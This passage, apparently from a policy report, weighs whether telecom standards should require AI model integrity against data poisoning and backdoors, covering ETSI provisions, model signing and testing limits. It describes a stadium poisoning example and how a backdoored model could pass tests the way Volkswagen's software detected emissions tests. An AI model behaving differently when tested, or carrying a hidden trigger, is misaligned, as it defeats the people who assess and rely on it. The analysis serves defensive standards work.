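3GPP's phrase "left to the implementation" does not specify which company is responsible. In the load-balancing case, one vendor may write the training software and another may build the base station that runs the model, while the operator collects the reports and starts the training. Any of them could filter the reports, and each could reasonably assume that another does.

Ericsson has given several answers about who should secure AI systems. Discussing the core network's analytics function in its 2024 paper, it writes that "vendors must step in" because 3GPP specifies no AI-specific controls. At the end of that paper, it divides the work more carefully, making suppliers responsible for the security and quality of their products and operators responsible for configuring them securely and running them from day to day. In the later paper, Ericsson assigns the job of securing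 AI systems to "telecom stakeholders", which could mean almost anyone in the industry.

The division of responsibility between suppliers and operators is reasonable for ordinary equipment, but preventing poisoning can require action from both. A supplier might provide a good filter but leave it off by default, since the right setting depends on local traffic. The operator might then install the product without knowing that the filter needs a setting. Each could claim to have done its part, but the false reports would still reach the model. Hosted services complicate the division further, because a supplier that runs rApps from its own cloud takes over some of the daily operation that Ericsson assigns to operators. The operator and its suppliers can agree in a contract who filters the training data and who withdraws a model that starts to behave oddly, but the 2022 draft does not require them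 to do so.

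## The case for writing requirements into standards

A standards body could specify which company must provide a protection and make that protection a condition of conformity. Governments, researchers and buyers have called for such standards, though usually for AI or telecom security as a whole and rarely for poisoned models.

### Who has asked for requirements

In May 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code of practice on AI security, which it planned to take to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. The draft in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* went further on poisoning than 3GPP had. It required developers, operators and those who control the data to check and sanitise that data when designing a model, and again when revising the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.

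DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 116 of 123 respondents gave a view on the overall plan. Of those, 80% agreed with it and 11% did not, so a large majority supported writing AI security requirements into a standard. Far fewer wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory straight away. That was a frequent theme among the roughly 13 respondents who did not agree, but so was the opposite view that no new standard was needed. DSIT called a theme frequent if at least 15% of those answering raised it, so a few people would have been enough. DSIT decided against compulsion for now, citing the support for its plan.

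Respondents also influenced which provisions were mandatory. After their comments, DSIT changed a provision on releasing cryptographic hashes from "should" to "shall" and one on restoring a system to a known good state from "shall" to "should". The hash provision concerns only file integrity.

Parts of the industry were less keen. Most of the members who contributed to the response from techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, saw no need for a new national code. ACCA, an accountancy body, supported the code as a step towards a global standard, but thought that the companies working most closely with AI were best placed to manage such fast-changing risks. Local councils, by contrast, named security concerns and a lack of standards as key barriers to adopting AI, according to the Local Government Association's briefing *Call for views on the cyber security of AI*.

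The most relevant government document on mobile networks is the *Open RAN Security Report* (2023), produced jointly by Australia, India, Japan and the United States through the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group. It lists 55 threats that affect open radio networks but not traditional ones. Sixteen of them concern machine learning: poisoned training data, altered models, and attacks through transfer learning, in which a new model inherits flaws from an older one. The working group rated these threats high for O-RAN's slower controller and its rApps, and medium for the faster controller and its xApps. It listed poisoning as an open challenge because it knew of no established best practice for comprehensively securing models against it. The group tested only one interface in the laboratory and left the AI functions for later.

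The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group observed that the industry appeared to be working on mitigations for poisoning, and it did not ask for a binding rule. Its example was 3GPP's study of the radio network, where the potential requirements entry in SA3's November 2022 draft was already "N/A". The group concluded that further specification work could close other gaps it had found in O-RAN's security documents, such as components with no security controls. That conclusion supports writing more requirements in general.

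*Beyond Fragmented Standards*, a survey of 6G security by Barua, Khan and colleagues, lists poisoning among the new risks and warns that without standardised security-by-design principles, networks will be more open to coordinated attacks. The warning appears in the introduction as a reason for the survey, and the paper does not measure the effect.

### Protection that buyers cannot see

The economist George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to explain the problem of hidden quality. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and buyers' offers fall with it. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on EU product security law, calls information security a textbook case of such a market.

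An operator cannot tell whether a vendor that claims to have protected a model has actually done so. The operator therefore has no reason to pay more for that claim, and a vendor that did the work has to absorb the cost.

The UK government found similar pressure in the wider market for network equipment. According to its *UK Telecoms Supply Chain Review Report* (DCMS, 2019), operators are skilled at playing vendors off against each other on price, and in extreme cases this can threaten investment in areas such as security that are "difficult to observe".

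Some invented figures illustrate when a vendor would decline to pay for protection. Suppose it costs €300,000 a year to protect the load-balancing model that a vendor supplies to one operator, and that protection cuts the annual chance of a successful poisoning attack from 5% to 1%. A successful attack does €20 million of damage, of which the vendor bears €2 million in repairs and lost orders and the operator bears €6 million in refunds and staff time. The other €12 million falls on the public, including subscribers who can't make calls and shops that can't take payments.

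Protection lowers the chance of an attack by four percentage points, so in an average year it saves 4% of what each party would lose in an attack. That is €80,000 for the vendor, €240,000 for the operator and €480,000 for the public, or €800,000 in total. Protection costs €300,000, so society gains €500,000. But the vendor would pay the whole cost and save only €80,000, so it declines.

If the operator could see the protection, the two companies could make a deal. The vendor needs another €220,000 to break even and the protection is worth €240,000 to the operator, so any price in between would suit both. But if the operator can't see it, a vendor that takes the money and does nothing ends up €220,000 better off than one that provides the protection, and an operator that realises this won't pay. A requirement could make the deal possible, provided that someone the operator trusts can test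 whether the product meets it.

Buyers might instead test models themselves. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a market in which sellers may misrepresent a model's quality, and buyers can try it on their own data before paying. Such a trial should help an operator reject an inaccurate model, but it is much less useful against a backdoor whose trigger the operator doesn't know.

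Labels are another possibility. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a user study with a simulated market of good and bad AI systems, argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if labels for low accuracy reliably flag the bad systems. A label for poisoning would have to reliably flag behaviour that the attacker designed to stay hidden. DSIT considered a lighter form of disclosure, a guide that AI developers would fill in to tell customers how they had secured a product. It dropped the idea because of the burden, possible liability, and doubts that it would improve practice as much as a code.

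A sceptic could answer that operators have lawyers and can protect themselves by contract. The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group recommends that operators and vendors agree on security requirements and responsibilities in this way. A contract could let the operator's auditors inspect the training process, or make the vendor pay damages after an attack.

However, DCMS's *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (2020), an assessment of the UK's planned telecom security law, lists the complexity of delivering, monitoring and enforcing such contracts among four reasons why the market fails to reward security. The others are unclear standards, losses that fall outside the industry, and customers who care more about cost and quality. A contract also has to define what counts as a protected model. Lawyers could cite a standard's definition instead of negotiating a new one each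 time, so contracts are only a partial substitute for standards.

Reputation probably disciplines vendors less than contracts do. It works only if customers learn why a network failed, and a failure caused by a poisoned load-balancing model on a busy night might look like bad planning. An operator that discovered the cause might still stay with the vendor because, as DCMS noted in 2019, replacing equipment already installed in a mobile network is expensive.

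### Losses that fall on other people

If protection cost slightly more, making it visible would not be enough. At a cost of €400,000 a year, it would save the vendor and the operator only €320,000 between them, so no price would suit both. Society would still benefit overall because of the public's share of the savings.

| Annual cost of protection | Would the vendor pay alone? (saves €80,000) | Would vendor and operator agree if protection were visible? (save €320,000) | Would society gain? (saves €800,000) |
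|---|---|---|---|
| €300,000 | no | yes | yes, by €500,000 |
| €400,000 | no | no | yes, by €400,000 |
| €900,000 | no | no | no, it would lose €100,000 |

In the last row, a requirement would waste money, so supporters need some evidence that real costs are lower than real benefits. There is little such evidence. In the AI consultation, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, but DSIT received very little data on how much it would cost. In 2020, DCMS could not properly estimate operators' costs. Its discussions with large operators suggested that a roughly median-sized operator might pay over £10 million at first and a similar amount later, but those amounts were for a whole network security programme. The invented figures therefore show how a market can under-supply protection, but they are not evidence that mobile networks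 do.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a related result with a formal economic model. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms and decides how much to spend on safety before negotiating its fees. Even though the firms can see what it spent, the provider may spend less than would be best for the industry or for society, because the fees don't fully reward it for the benefit. In a mobile network, the provider would be the company that trains the model, and the firms would be competing operators.

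Tsoy also offers some support for leaving integrity to implementers. Competition generally makes the firms that use the model spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, so operators competing for subscribers might take on some of the vendor's safety work. A compulsory minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Unlike a random error, an attacker would look for the least protected network.

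The main alternative to a requirement here is liability. If the vendor had to compensate everyone harmed by an attack, protection would save the vendor the full €800,000. The vendor would then pay for protection in the first two rows and could choose the cheapest technique that worked.

Claims against the vendor would be hard to prove. Few subscribers would sue over one evening without service, and those who did would have to show that false reports had caused it. If the operator and the public recovered only a quarter of their combined €18 million loss, the vendor would face €4.5 million in claims on top of its own €2 million loss. Protection would then save it €260,000 a year, less than even the cheaper protection costs. If they recovered a third, the saving would rise to €320,000 and the vendor would pay for the cheaper protection. A written requirement could help claimants by giving the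 court a specific duty that the vendor had broken, although a vendor that had met the requirement might use its conformity as a defence.

A voluntary standard alone does not solve the spillover problem. In the second row, the vendor and the operator both prefer the unprotected product, so the operator would not ask for conformity. The public's losses are therefore an argument for a legal requirement. DCMS reached that conclusion about network security in 2020, when it wrote that guidance gave operators too little incentive to take account of the full costs and benefits.

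The UK passed its Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021 and is still reviewing how well it works. Digital Policy Alert's *Government inquiry into Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 sections 1 to 13* (2026) records that the government collected evidence on the Act's impact and effectiveness from August to October 2026.

### Models that cross vendor boundaries

Supporters can argue for a model integrity requirement even if 3GPP confines itself to making products work together, as some opponents say it should. A company that runs another company's model cannot judge it from the file alone. It needs evidence, such as a signature and a record of the training data, and the two companies can exchange that evidence only if they agree on its format and meaning. A common standard becomes more useful as the number of suppliers grows. If four companies make models and five make equipment that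 runs them, they need up to 20 separate agreements without one. With a standard, each of the nine companies only has to implement a single format.

Open networks also make it less clear who should check a model. The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group found that security responsibilities are less clearly defined in open networks than in single-vendor networks. It considers the operator ultimately accountable for setting requirements and enforcing them across its suppliers. The group also found that five of the ten components and interfaces with high-rated risks were associated with AI functions.

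This argument is limited, because two products can exchange signatures in a common format even if the first vendor never looked for poisoned data. The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group itself says that technical specifications are necessarily limited to interoperable design and the associated controls, and that companies should add other measures that don't need a standard. It also expects ordinary IT security practice to cover most of what open networks need. 3GPP could perhaps adopt an existing signature format and require nothing more.

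Supporters can reply that the two vendors must also agree on what the evidence means. For example, a field might record that the sender has checked a model for poisoning. If one vendor ticks it after a week of simulated attacks and another after a brief look at a chart, the receiving product can't sensibly use the field to decide whether to load the model. 3GPP would have to define what the check must achieve, and that would be a requirement on behavioural integrity. This reply is good when the receiving product acts on the field, but it doesn't show that every vendor must run the check, because 3GPP could let the sender leave the field blank.

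### A common floor

A standard would help small operators that lack the staff and bargaining power to negotiate protection themselves. They could demand conformity to the standard in one sentence, and the vendor would have good reason to build the protection into the product it sells to everyone.

Many buyers don't know what to demand. DSIT surveyed 350 UK businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it, and published the results with the call for views. It found that 39% expected no specific security features from AI companies, another 33% were unsure, and 47% had no security practices specific to AI. The sample covered seven sectors and did not represent businesses as a whole, and telecom operators presumably know more about security than most. But a small operator buying its first rApp could be in much the same position.

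A minimum requirement also protects careful vendors from being undercut. DCMS expected equal security standards to make it harder for vendors to gain a competitive advantage at the expense of security.

The cost could still fall hardest on the small companies that a minimum requirement is meant to help. When the UK government wrote detailed rules under its telecom security law, it exempted micro businesses and eased the burden on small ones, according to the committee that reviews its impact assessments (RPC, 2022). A requirement on the vendor's product would create less work for a small operator than a duty on the operator itself, though the vendor would probably charge more for the product.

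A more serious worry is that a weak requirement could discourage vendors from exceeding it. DCMS said that its requirements would be a "floor" and that it would encourage operators to exceed them. Given the hidden-quality argument, that encouragement may not achieve much. If operators can see only whether a product conforms, a vendor that does more than the minimum cannot prove it and won't be paid for it, so it may cut back. *Certifying Ghosts* argues that a security mark that no longer reflects real security is worse than none, because it moves risk to the buyers least able to see it. A "model integrity" mark that required only a signed file would have this fault if operators thought it covered poisoning.

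Standards writers can reduce the danger by labeling a file-integrity rule as such, and by defining more than one level of protection so that a careful vendor can show it has done more. They can also revise the minimum requirement as attacks change, as DCMS planned to do for its own. Economic theory doesn't settle whether a weak minimum is harmful. Tsoy reports that weak regulation could backfire in an earlier model of AI supply chains by Laufer and colleagues, but the effect did not appear in Tsoy's own model, which includes competition and bargaining.

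Large vendors might also write the minimum requirement to suit themselves. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia dominate the world market for network equipment, as DCMS reported, and all three propose text in SA3. They could favour a requirement that their products already meet, or one with paperwork that a start-up making rApps could not afford. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had a similar concern about testing, and advised that vendor-controlled certification schemes would add no value to the UK's plans.

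If 3GPP leaves countermeasures to implementation, each vendor decides alone what to do. In a standards group, operators, competitors and governments can at least object, and in the UK consultation, outside comments changed a "should" to a "shall". SA3's record is less reassuring, since the note on poisoning that Ericsson drafted in 2022 went into the study word for word. A small operator probably can't spare an engineer for SA3's meetings, so it would depend on larger operators or a government to argue for minimum requirements that meet its needs.

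## The case for fixing the result and leaving the method open

A standard can bind a vendor without prescribing a particular defence. It can specify a result the product must achieve, or the steps the vendor must take and the evidence it must keep. Supporters of this middle position accept that no single technique suits every model, but they think a standards body can still set requirements.

### Rules about methods, results and management

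Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have long faced the same choice. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule, like a method requirement in a standard, names the equipment or steps a company must use. A performance-based rule, like an outcome requirement, sets a result the company must achieve, such as keeping workers' exposure to a chemical below a limit, and lets the company choose how. A management-based rule, like a process requirement, makes the company plan. The company must identify hazards, choose its own controls, check that they work and usually keep records for an inspector.

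Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best kind of rule depends on how easily the regulator can measure results and how similar the companies are. If results are easy to measure, a performance-based rule is practical. If the companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable, the regulator can find one technology that suits them all. If neither is true, they see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, because companies usually know more about their own risks than the regulator does. They add that companies may have little motive to act on that knowledge or share it.

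Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore made meat and poultry plants adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant lists what could go wrong at every stage of processing and identifies the points where it can control each hazard. It chooses its own equipment and sets its own limit for each point, then monitors the point, corrects any breach and keeps records.

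Like bacteria in meat, poisoned training data can enter at many points and is hard to detect in the finished product. For a load-balancing model, the control points might be when the phones' reports arrive, when the training set is assembled and when the new model is installed.

Coglianese and Lazer also note that a regulator can use different kinds of rule for different parts of a problem. A standard could therefore require a specific method for file integrity, where one technique suits every model. For behavioural integrity, the choice is mainly between requiring an outcome and requiring a process, and depends largely on what testers can measure.

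### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a European Standard in December 2025, after consulting through national standards bodies in more than 30 countries. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the standard grew out of the UK code of practice on which DSIT consulted in 2024 and earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. ETSI had first issued the text in April 2025 as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, and added a guide with worked examples, TR 104 128, in May. Wired-Gov reports that the UK will now update its code to match the standard.

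The upgrade changed the document's status more than its content. At least seven of the eight provisions in the table below have the same wording in the specification and the European Standard.

ETSI sets out 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They cover topics including staff training, threat analysis, supply chains, testing and the disposal of old models. Each principle contains numbered provisions marked "shall" or "should". Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports a total of 72 provisions in the April specification.

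The duties fall mainly on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity. One company can hold several roles. In ZTE's load-balancing design, the mobile operator trains the model on its subscribers' reports and then runs it, so the operator would be both a developer and a system operator, and probably a data custodian too. The vendor that wrote the training software would presumably also be a developer. Many provisions give developers and system operators the same duty, so the two companies would still need a contract to divide the work.

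The standard is voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that deadline did not oblige any company to comply. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI presents the standard as aligned with the EU's AI Act, but CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to support that law. Governments can give a voluntary standard legal force later. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australia did so for smart devices in March 2026, when compulsory rules based on another ETSI standard took effect.

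### What the integrity provisions require

ETSI rarely specifies what evidence a company must show. The third column of the table therefore lists what a careful assessor could reasonably request.

| Provision | Who acts | Evidence of compliance | What the implementer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2: design and build the system to withstand adversarial attacks | developers and system operators ("shall") | threat analysis, with test results for each control | which attacks to test, how strong they are and how much damage is tolerable |
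| 5.1.3-1.3: apply controls to the risks identified | system operators ("shall") | list of risks, with reasons for each decision | which risks to accept, given the cost and its own risk tolerance |
| 5.1.3-2: pass on threats that developers cannot resolve | developers tell system operators, who tell end-users ("shall") | dated notices | when a threat counts as unresolved, and how much detail to give |
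| 5.2.1-4.1: check and sanitise data | developers, data custodians and system operators ("shall") | filtering software and a log of rejected data | which checks to use |
| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations on released models before using them | developers and system operators ("shall") | dated results for the exact version in use | which evaluations to run, and the pass mark |
| 5.2.4-1.2: release cryptographic hashes of model components | developers ("shall") | a published hash that matches the file | the hash algorithm and where to publish |
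| 5.2.4-2: document training data from public sources | developers ("shall") | a record of where the data came from and how the model uses it | how detailed the record is |
| 5.4.2-2: analyse logs for anomalies, including signs of poisoning | system operators ("should") | alerts and review reports | whether to do it at all |

The provision on hashes is the easiest to check, because a hash either matches the file or doesn't. But ETSI asks for a hash but not a signature, and an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) partly addresses this by suggesting that open-access developers publish the hash in several places. The duty also covers only components that a developer makes available to others, so it wouldn't apply to an operator that trains and runs its own load-balancing model.

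The duty to "withstand" attacks covers the stadium example, because ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, but the duty doesn't specify how well a model must withstand them. If a model copes with 10 modified handsets but fails against 20, an assessor can't tell from the text whether it complies. ETSI's guide recommends analysing the threats, documenting each control and linking it to specific tests. This gives the assessor evidence to examine, but no threshold for passing.

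ETSI lets system operators weigh the cost of controls against their "corporate risk tolerance". In the invented figures used earlier, protecting the load-balancing model cost €300,000 a year and saved the operator €240,000. An operator paying the full cost could record that comparison, accept the risk and arguably comply with 5.1.3-1.3, even though protection would also have saved the public €480,000. The assessor would then have to decide whether an unprotected system could still "withstand" attacks under 5.1.2-2.

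The duty to pass on unresolved threats depends on someone finding them. ETSI requires developers to analyse threats, but says only that the analysis "should" include attacks such as data poisoning. A developer that never considers poisoning may have nothing to report. It is also unclear whether a phone subscriber counts as an end-user of a load-balancing model and so must be warned.

Re-running evaluations may be less demanding in practice than it sounds. Under ETSI's guide, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can consult external evaluations instead of doing independent tests.

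The provision on public training data is mainly useful after an attack. ETSI concedes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If someone later reports that an attacker tampered with a website, a developer with good records can check whether it used data from that site. The provision does not cover the stadium attack, because phones' reports to an operator are not public data.

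The duty to check and sanitise data, already in the UK's draft code, is more relevant to the stadium. It would require someone to examine the phones' reports, though a very weak filter might be enough to comply.

ETSI says system operators "shall" log system and user actions, but only that they "should" analyse the logs. An operator could therefore conform without ever reading its logs, even if they contained years of evidence of an attack.

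### How an assessor would judge conformity

ETSI assigned the question of evidence to a companion document, TS 104 216, which it describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing this document, so ETSI released the requirements before it had finished the method for assessing them. The guide doesn't provide that method either, because ETSI excluded how to verify conformity from its scope.

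TS 104 216 could determine what kind of requirement 5.1.2-2 is in practice. "Withstand" becomes a process requirement if assessors only have to confirm that a developer has analysed the threats, but an outcome requirement if they have to run specified attacks and measure the damage. However, ETSI lists TS 104 216 as an informative reference, which companies don't have to follow to conform, so a vendor could rely on some other assessment unless a buyer or certification scheme insisted on ETSI's method.

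A single assessment may also not be enough for a model that keeps training. A separate specification from another ETSI committee, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), addresses repeated assessment.

ETSI has written more specific rules for the computing platforms that host AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), TS 104 033 bans remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a system. It also includes support for secure boot, which helps ensure that nobody has altered system components, and for a "model bill of materials", a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory, since data-centre platforms are probably more alike than the models that run on them.

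### One duty drafted four ways

The earlier stadium example shows how much a standard's wording matters. Ninety unmodified phones rate the small cell's reception at 40, while ten modified phones each send up to ten ratings of 100. Suppose three vendors sell models that estimate the cell's reception from these ratings.

- Vendor A takes the average but accepts only one rating per phone. Its estimate is 46.
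- Vendor B takes the median and accepts every rating. Its estimate is 100.
- Vendor C takes the median and accepts only one rating per phone. Its estimate is 40, the same as without the attack.

The wording of the four clauses below is invented.

| Type of clause | Wording | What a tester can check | Who fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Countermeasures against false ratings are left to the implementation." | nothing | nobody |
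| Process | "The vendor shall assess the risk of false ratings, choose controls, record its reasons and test the controls before each release." | whether the records exist and match the product | any vendor with missing or untrue records |
| Outcome | "When 10% of phones send false ratings, up to ten each, the estimate shall stay within 10% of the estimate without them." | the size of the error under attack | A and B |
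| Method | "The model shall use no more than one rating per phone." | how many ratings from one phone the model uses | B |

The method clause is quick to test. A tester sends ten ratings from one phone and counts how many the model uses. But vendor A passes even though its estimate is 15% too high. A fourth vendor might resist the attack better than A by giving more weight to phones with a long record of accurate reports, yet it would fail if it used two ratings from one of those phones.

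To check the outcome clause, the tester must run the vendor's software twice, once on honest ratings and once with the false ones added, and compare the estimates. This takes more work and requires access to the training process, but it reveals the errors of both A and B. The clause also leaves vendors free to use a better method if they have one.

Under the process clause, vendor B could comply honestly. It might reason that a median resists extreme ratings. It might then test the median with one false rating from each modified phone and get 40, the right answer. A good assessor might ask why B hadn't tried several ratings per phone, but a less experienced one would see a complete file. The assessor can fail B if B's records promise a limit on ratings that the product doesn't have.

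Whoever chooses the percentage in the outcome clause largely decides how much protection it provides. If the clause applied when 1% of phones sent false ratings, instead of 10%, all three vendors would pass, because A's estimate would rise only to 40.6 and the other two would stay at 40.

### Vague requirements and narrow tests

People who want firm requirements can object that ETSI's wording is too vague for anyone to fail. Vendors may dislike the vagueness too. The Mercatus Center, a US research centre, notes that companies following a prescribed design can be confident they comply, whereas performance standards can leave them unsure what they have to do. A vendor told to "withstand" attacks could spend a lot on protection and still not know whether an assessor will accept it.

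ETSI can reply that its baseline covers everything from hospital chatbots to fraud detection, and no single error limit would make sense for all of them. A body with a narrower subject could set the limits. 3GPP or the O-RAN Alliance, for example, could define a test for load balancing and refer to ETSI's standard for the general duties. 3GPP would then have to examine how a model behaves, which it put outside its scope in 2022, but it would not have to standardise the algorithm. Even within one use, a uniform limit could be too strict for some networks and too lax for others. Coglianese and Lazer identify this weakness in performance standards generally.

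Precise outcomes create a different problem, because a product can pass the test and behave differently afterwards. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns regulators not to treat performance-based rules as a panacea and urges them to look closely at enforcement. With Jennifer Nash, he also studied the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and adjusted the engine. The compliance company Nimonik's blog post about that study, *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, describes a very similar scandal over truck engines in the 1990s.

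A model with a backdoor could pass a test in much the same way, although its vendor, unlike Volkswagen, might not know the backdoor is there. Testers can make such a model less likely to pass by varying the attacks and keeping some secret, but they can't try every possible trigger. A process requirement on where training data and pre-trained components come from would cover some of what the tests miss.

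### Paperwork without security

Process requirements can produce documents and little else. The early years of HACCP, a food-safety system, give some support to this objection. US regulators inspected fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the product line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only review the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply. Meat and poultry plants had inspectors on site all the time, but those inspectors could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

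Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially if it is expensive to fix. A vendor might likewise be reluctant to write "we cannot reliably detect slow poisoning" in a notice to customers, although ETSI's provision on unresolved threats seems to require such a disclosure.

In their economic model, requiring a plan is enough when a company would benefit from a safety measure but hasn't looked for it because looking costs money. Once the company has found the measure, it will want to carry it out. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this idea, requiring companies to plan reductions but not to make them. If the measure would cost the company more than it saves, the regulator also has to penalise inaction.

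Protection would cost the hypothetical load-balancing vendor €220,000 a year more than it saves. If a standard required only a plan, the vendor would write one and do nothing more. It would pay for protection only if the expected penalty for going without exceeded €220,000 a year. If audits caught the failure one year in four, each penalty would have to exceed €880,000. A voluntary standard carries no fines, so the penalty would have to come from lost sales or a contract.

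Supporters of process duties can answer that even imperfect ones make it harder for everyone to assume someone else is filtering the data. After an attack, records can help investigators work out which reports entered the training set and who approved the model. An auditor who examines the product as well as the documents can catch a vendor that promised a filter and never built it.

Much depends on whether the auditor is independent. ETSI recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them. Outside auditors can make up for a regulator's lack of staff, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that an auditor chosen and paid by the company it checks has a reason to be lenient. A large operator could avoid this problem by appointing the auditor itself, while a small one would more likely have to accept the vendor's choice.

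People who would leave countermeasures to implementers worry instead that flexible rules will become fixed in practice. Coglianese and Lazer observe that companies can start to treat non-binding guidance as binding and so lose the freedom the rule gave them. ETSI states in its guide that companies may meet the provisions in ways other than its examples. But if buyers turn those examples into a checklist, a small vendor may find it easier to copy them than to defend a better technique.

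## Whether a model integrity requirement can be tested

A requirement is useful only if a tester can tell a pass from a fail and two laboratories testing the same product would reach the same verdict. A file integrity requirement can meet that condition if it specifies which files it covers, whose signatures are valid and when the product must check them. Behavioural integrity is much harder to test. Testers can measure how a model performs under particular attacks, but under standard cryptographic assumptions some backdoors would escape every practical test.

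### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers all the files that make up a model, including its weights and configuration. Signing and verifying a load-balancing model would work as follows.

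1. The developer's software computes a fingerprint of each file with a hash function such as SHA-256.
2. The software lists every file with its fingerprint in a document called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and stores the signature separately, so the model files themselves don't change.
4. The base station receives the package and uses the developer's public key to check the signature on the manifest.
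5. It hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. If a fingerprint differs or a file is missing, it refuses to load the model.

The method depends on two properties of a good hash function, which *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) calls collision resistance and preimage resistance. The first makes it extremely difficult to find two files with the same fingerprint, and the second makes it extremely difficult to construct a file that produces a given fingerprint. An attacker therefore can't alter the model and keep the old fingerprint. Nor can an attacker sign a new manifest without the private key.

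Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on a language model from IBM. Red Hat signed the model and verified it successfully, then deleted one configuration file and found that verification failed. In a similar conformity test, a tester could change a byte, remove a file or sign with the wrong key, then check whether the product still loads the model.

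A requirement to sign "the model" could leave out files that matter. Suppose a load-balancing model outputs a number from 1 to 5, and a configuration file specifies which cell each number stands for. Someone who swapped two entries could send phones to the wrong cell without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign only some of their files and treat templates and configuration as editable. The attack described in that paper fails if developers sign all the files together as one bundle and the bundle is checked when the model runs. Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, users could combine signed files that were never meant to work together.

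The requirement must also specify whose signature counts. The OpenSSF format accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys, so a stranger's signature can be technically valid. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers one way to tie a signature to a person or a training system. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the event. If a rogue employee signed a model in the company's name, the company could find the entry. An operator would still have to decide which identities to accept.

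A valid signature proves that somebody with the right key signed these exact files. It would still be valid if the key was stolen or if the vendor's own staff planted a backdoor before signing. Gan and Ghodsi assume that signers are trustworthy and the key system is secure. An old signature also stays valid, so an attacker might reinstall a signed version with a known weakness unless the product checks the version.

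### When to check, and which file

A product that checks the signature only on delivery would miss later tampering with the stored file. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and argue that systems should ideally verify a model every time before use. This requires hashing the model, which takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their system hashes models on the graphics chips that run them, and was up to 269 times faster than their baseline. A load-balancing model may be thousands of times smaller than GPT2-XL, so hashing time is a weak argument against checking it at every load.

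Another gap appears when the signed file isn't the one that runs. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. A vendor might do this to fit a model into a base station. Quantizing changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular format for quantized language models. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it under the study's rules and get an identical file. In a closer trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the main 4-bit format from the published information. After adding two missing details, a compiler setting and the precise recipe for compressing each part of the model, they rebuilt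 seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor.

The company that quantizes a model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest company could sign a backdoored version just as easily. To prove that the quantized file came from the signed original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. A standard could require vendors to record what is needed to repeat the conversion, and a tester could check the record by following it.

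For a base station that keeps training its own model, the operator's system could sign each new version.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

The obvious test for behavioural integrity is to run the model on many inputs and look for strange results. Suppose that a random test input fires a backdoor with probability *p*. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

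1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

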